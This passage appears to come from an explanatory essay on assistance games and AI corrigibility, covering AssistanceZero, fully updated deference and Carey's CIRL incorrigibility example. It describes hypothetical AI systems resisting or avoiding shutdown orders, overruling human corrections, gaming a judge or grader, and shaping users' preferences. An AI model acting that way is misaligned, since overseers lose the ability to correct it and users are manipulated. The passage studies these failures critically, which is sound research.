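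With the search, the assistant clearly uses its uncertainty, because the probabilities for the finished house enter the calculation that chooses its actions. But Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant without the search, using only the network's action probabilities, and it did just as well. This version has no step that explicitly uses the prediction of the house.

The network might still use an internal estimate of what the person wants, since all four outputs come from the same network. Or it might have learned rules that reproduce the search's choices. For example, when the assistant built walls too high and the person broke one block, the assistant broke the others at that height. It may have revised its estimate of the walls' height, or it may have learned to extend any removal along a row. Researchers could test this as they did with the Sokoban network, by changing the activations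 that seem to represent the height and seeing whether the assistant builds to the new height.

The difference matters most when a person corrects the machine in an unfamiliar way. A machine that is uncertain what people want has a reason to treat any objection as information. A network that has learned only to respond to broken blocks may ignore a spoken order to stop. Training selects for acting as if uncertain in the situations it covers, which could produce real uncertainty but doesn't guarantee it.

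Even the explicit uncertainty in AssistanceZero is narrow, because the assistant is unsure which house the person wants but is designed to assume that she wants its help. The reward also has to be set up carefully. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a model-free assistant only for its own actions, and they warn that this could encourage it to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

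Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The assistant would talk to a model playing a user with a hidden task, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions and less to gain by fooling the user. But the assistant might learn to pursue the judge's approval instead of the user's goal.

### How much of the problem assistance games solve

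Critics have argued that assistance games have serious gaps even for a machine that does plan under uncertainty. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital article, points out that a machine may prefer to learn what it needs by observing people and then stop deferring to them. In the hotel example, suppose the robot has learned that the booking is worth between 5 and 15 to Alice. Booking without asking is now worth 10, and asking adds nothing. If Alice mistakenly refuses one good booking in ten, asking is worth 9, so the robot would rather not let her stop it.

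Defenders can reply that a machine which has correctly learned what someone wants should sometimes overrule a mistaken order. This is reasonable if the machine is correct, but the off switch is there for cases where it isn't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in what it believes is humanity's favourite colour. The AI may be quite unsure about the colour, but it is certain that people want paperclips.

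*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have this effect. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. Because of a sign error, 10% of machines believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. These machines take it whatever the person says, even if ordered to shut down. The risky action is actually worth −50 half the time, so 5% of all cases end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No instructions from the person can make the average positive.

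If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting down any machine that does something else. But a faulty machine has a reason to avoid situations in which it would receive the order, if it can. Carey concludes that people shouldn't rely on the machine's uncertainty in place of a working off switch. In a trained network, the faulty assumption could be in the weights, where it would be harder to find than a sign error in a program.

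Another dispute is whether human preferences are the right target. Russell acknowledges that preferences change with experience, and that a machine might gradually shape them to make them easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI systems. If we judge a system only by whether people get what they say they want, we can't tell whether it respected their wishes or changed them.

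Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A good assistant would not manipulate its user into wanting something easier to provide, even if the user ended up satisfied. But developers would still have to train a network to follow the standards, and the network might learn to follow them only when a grader was likely to check.
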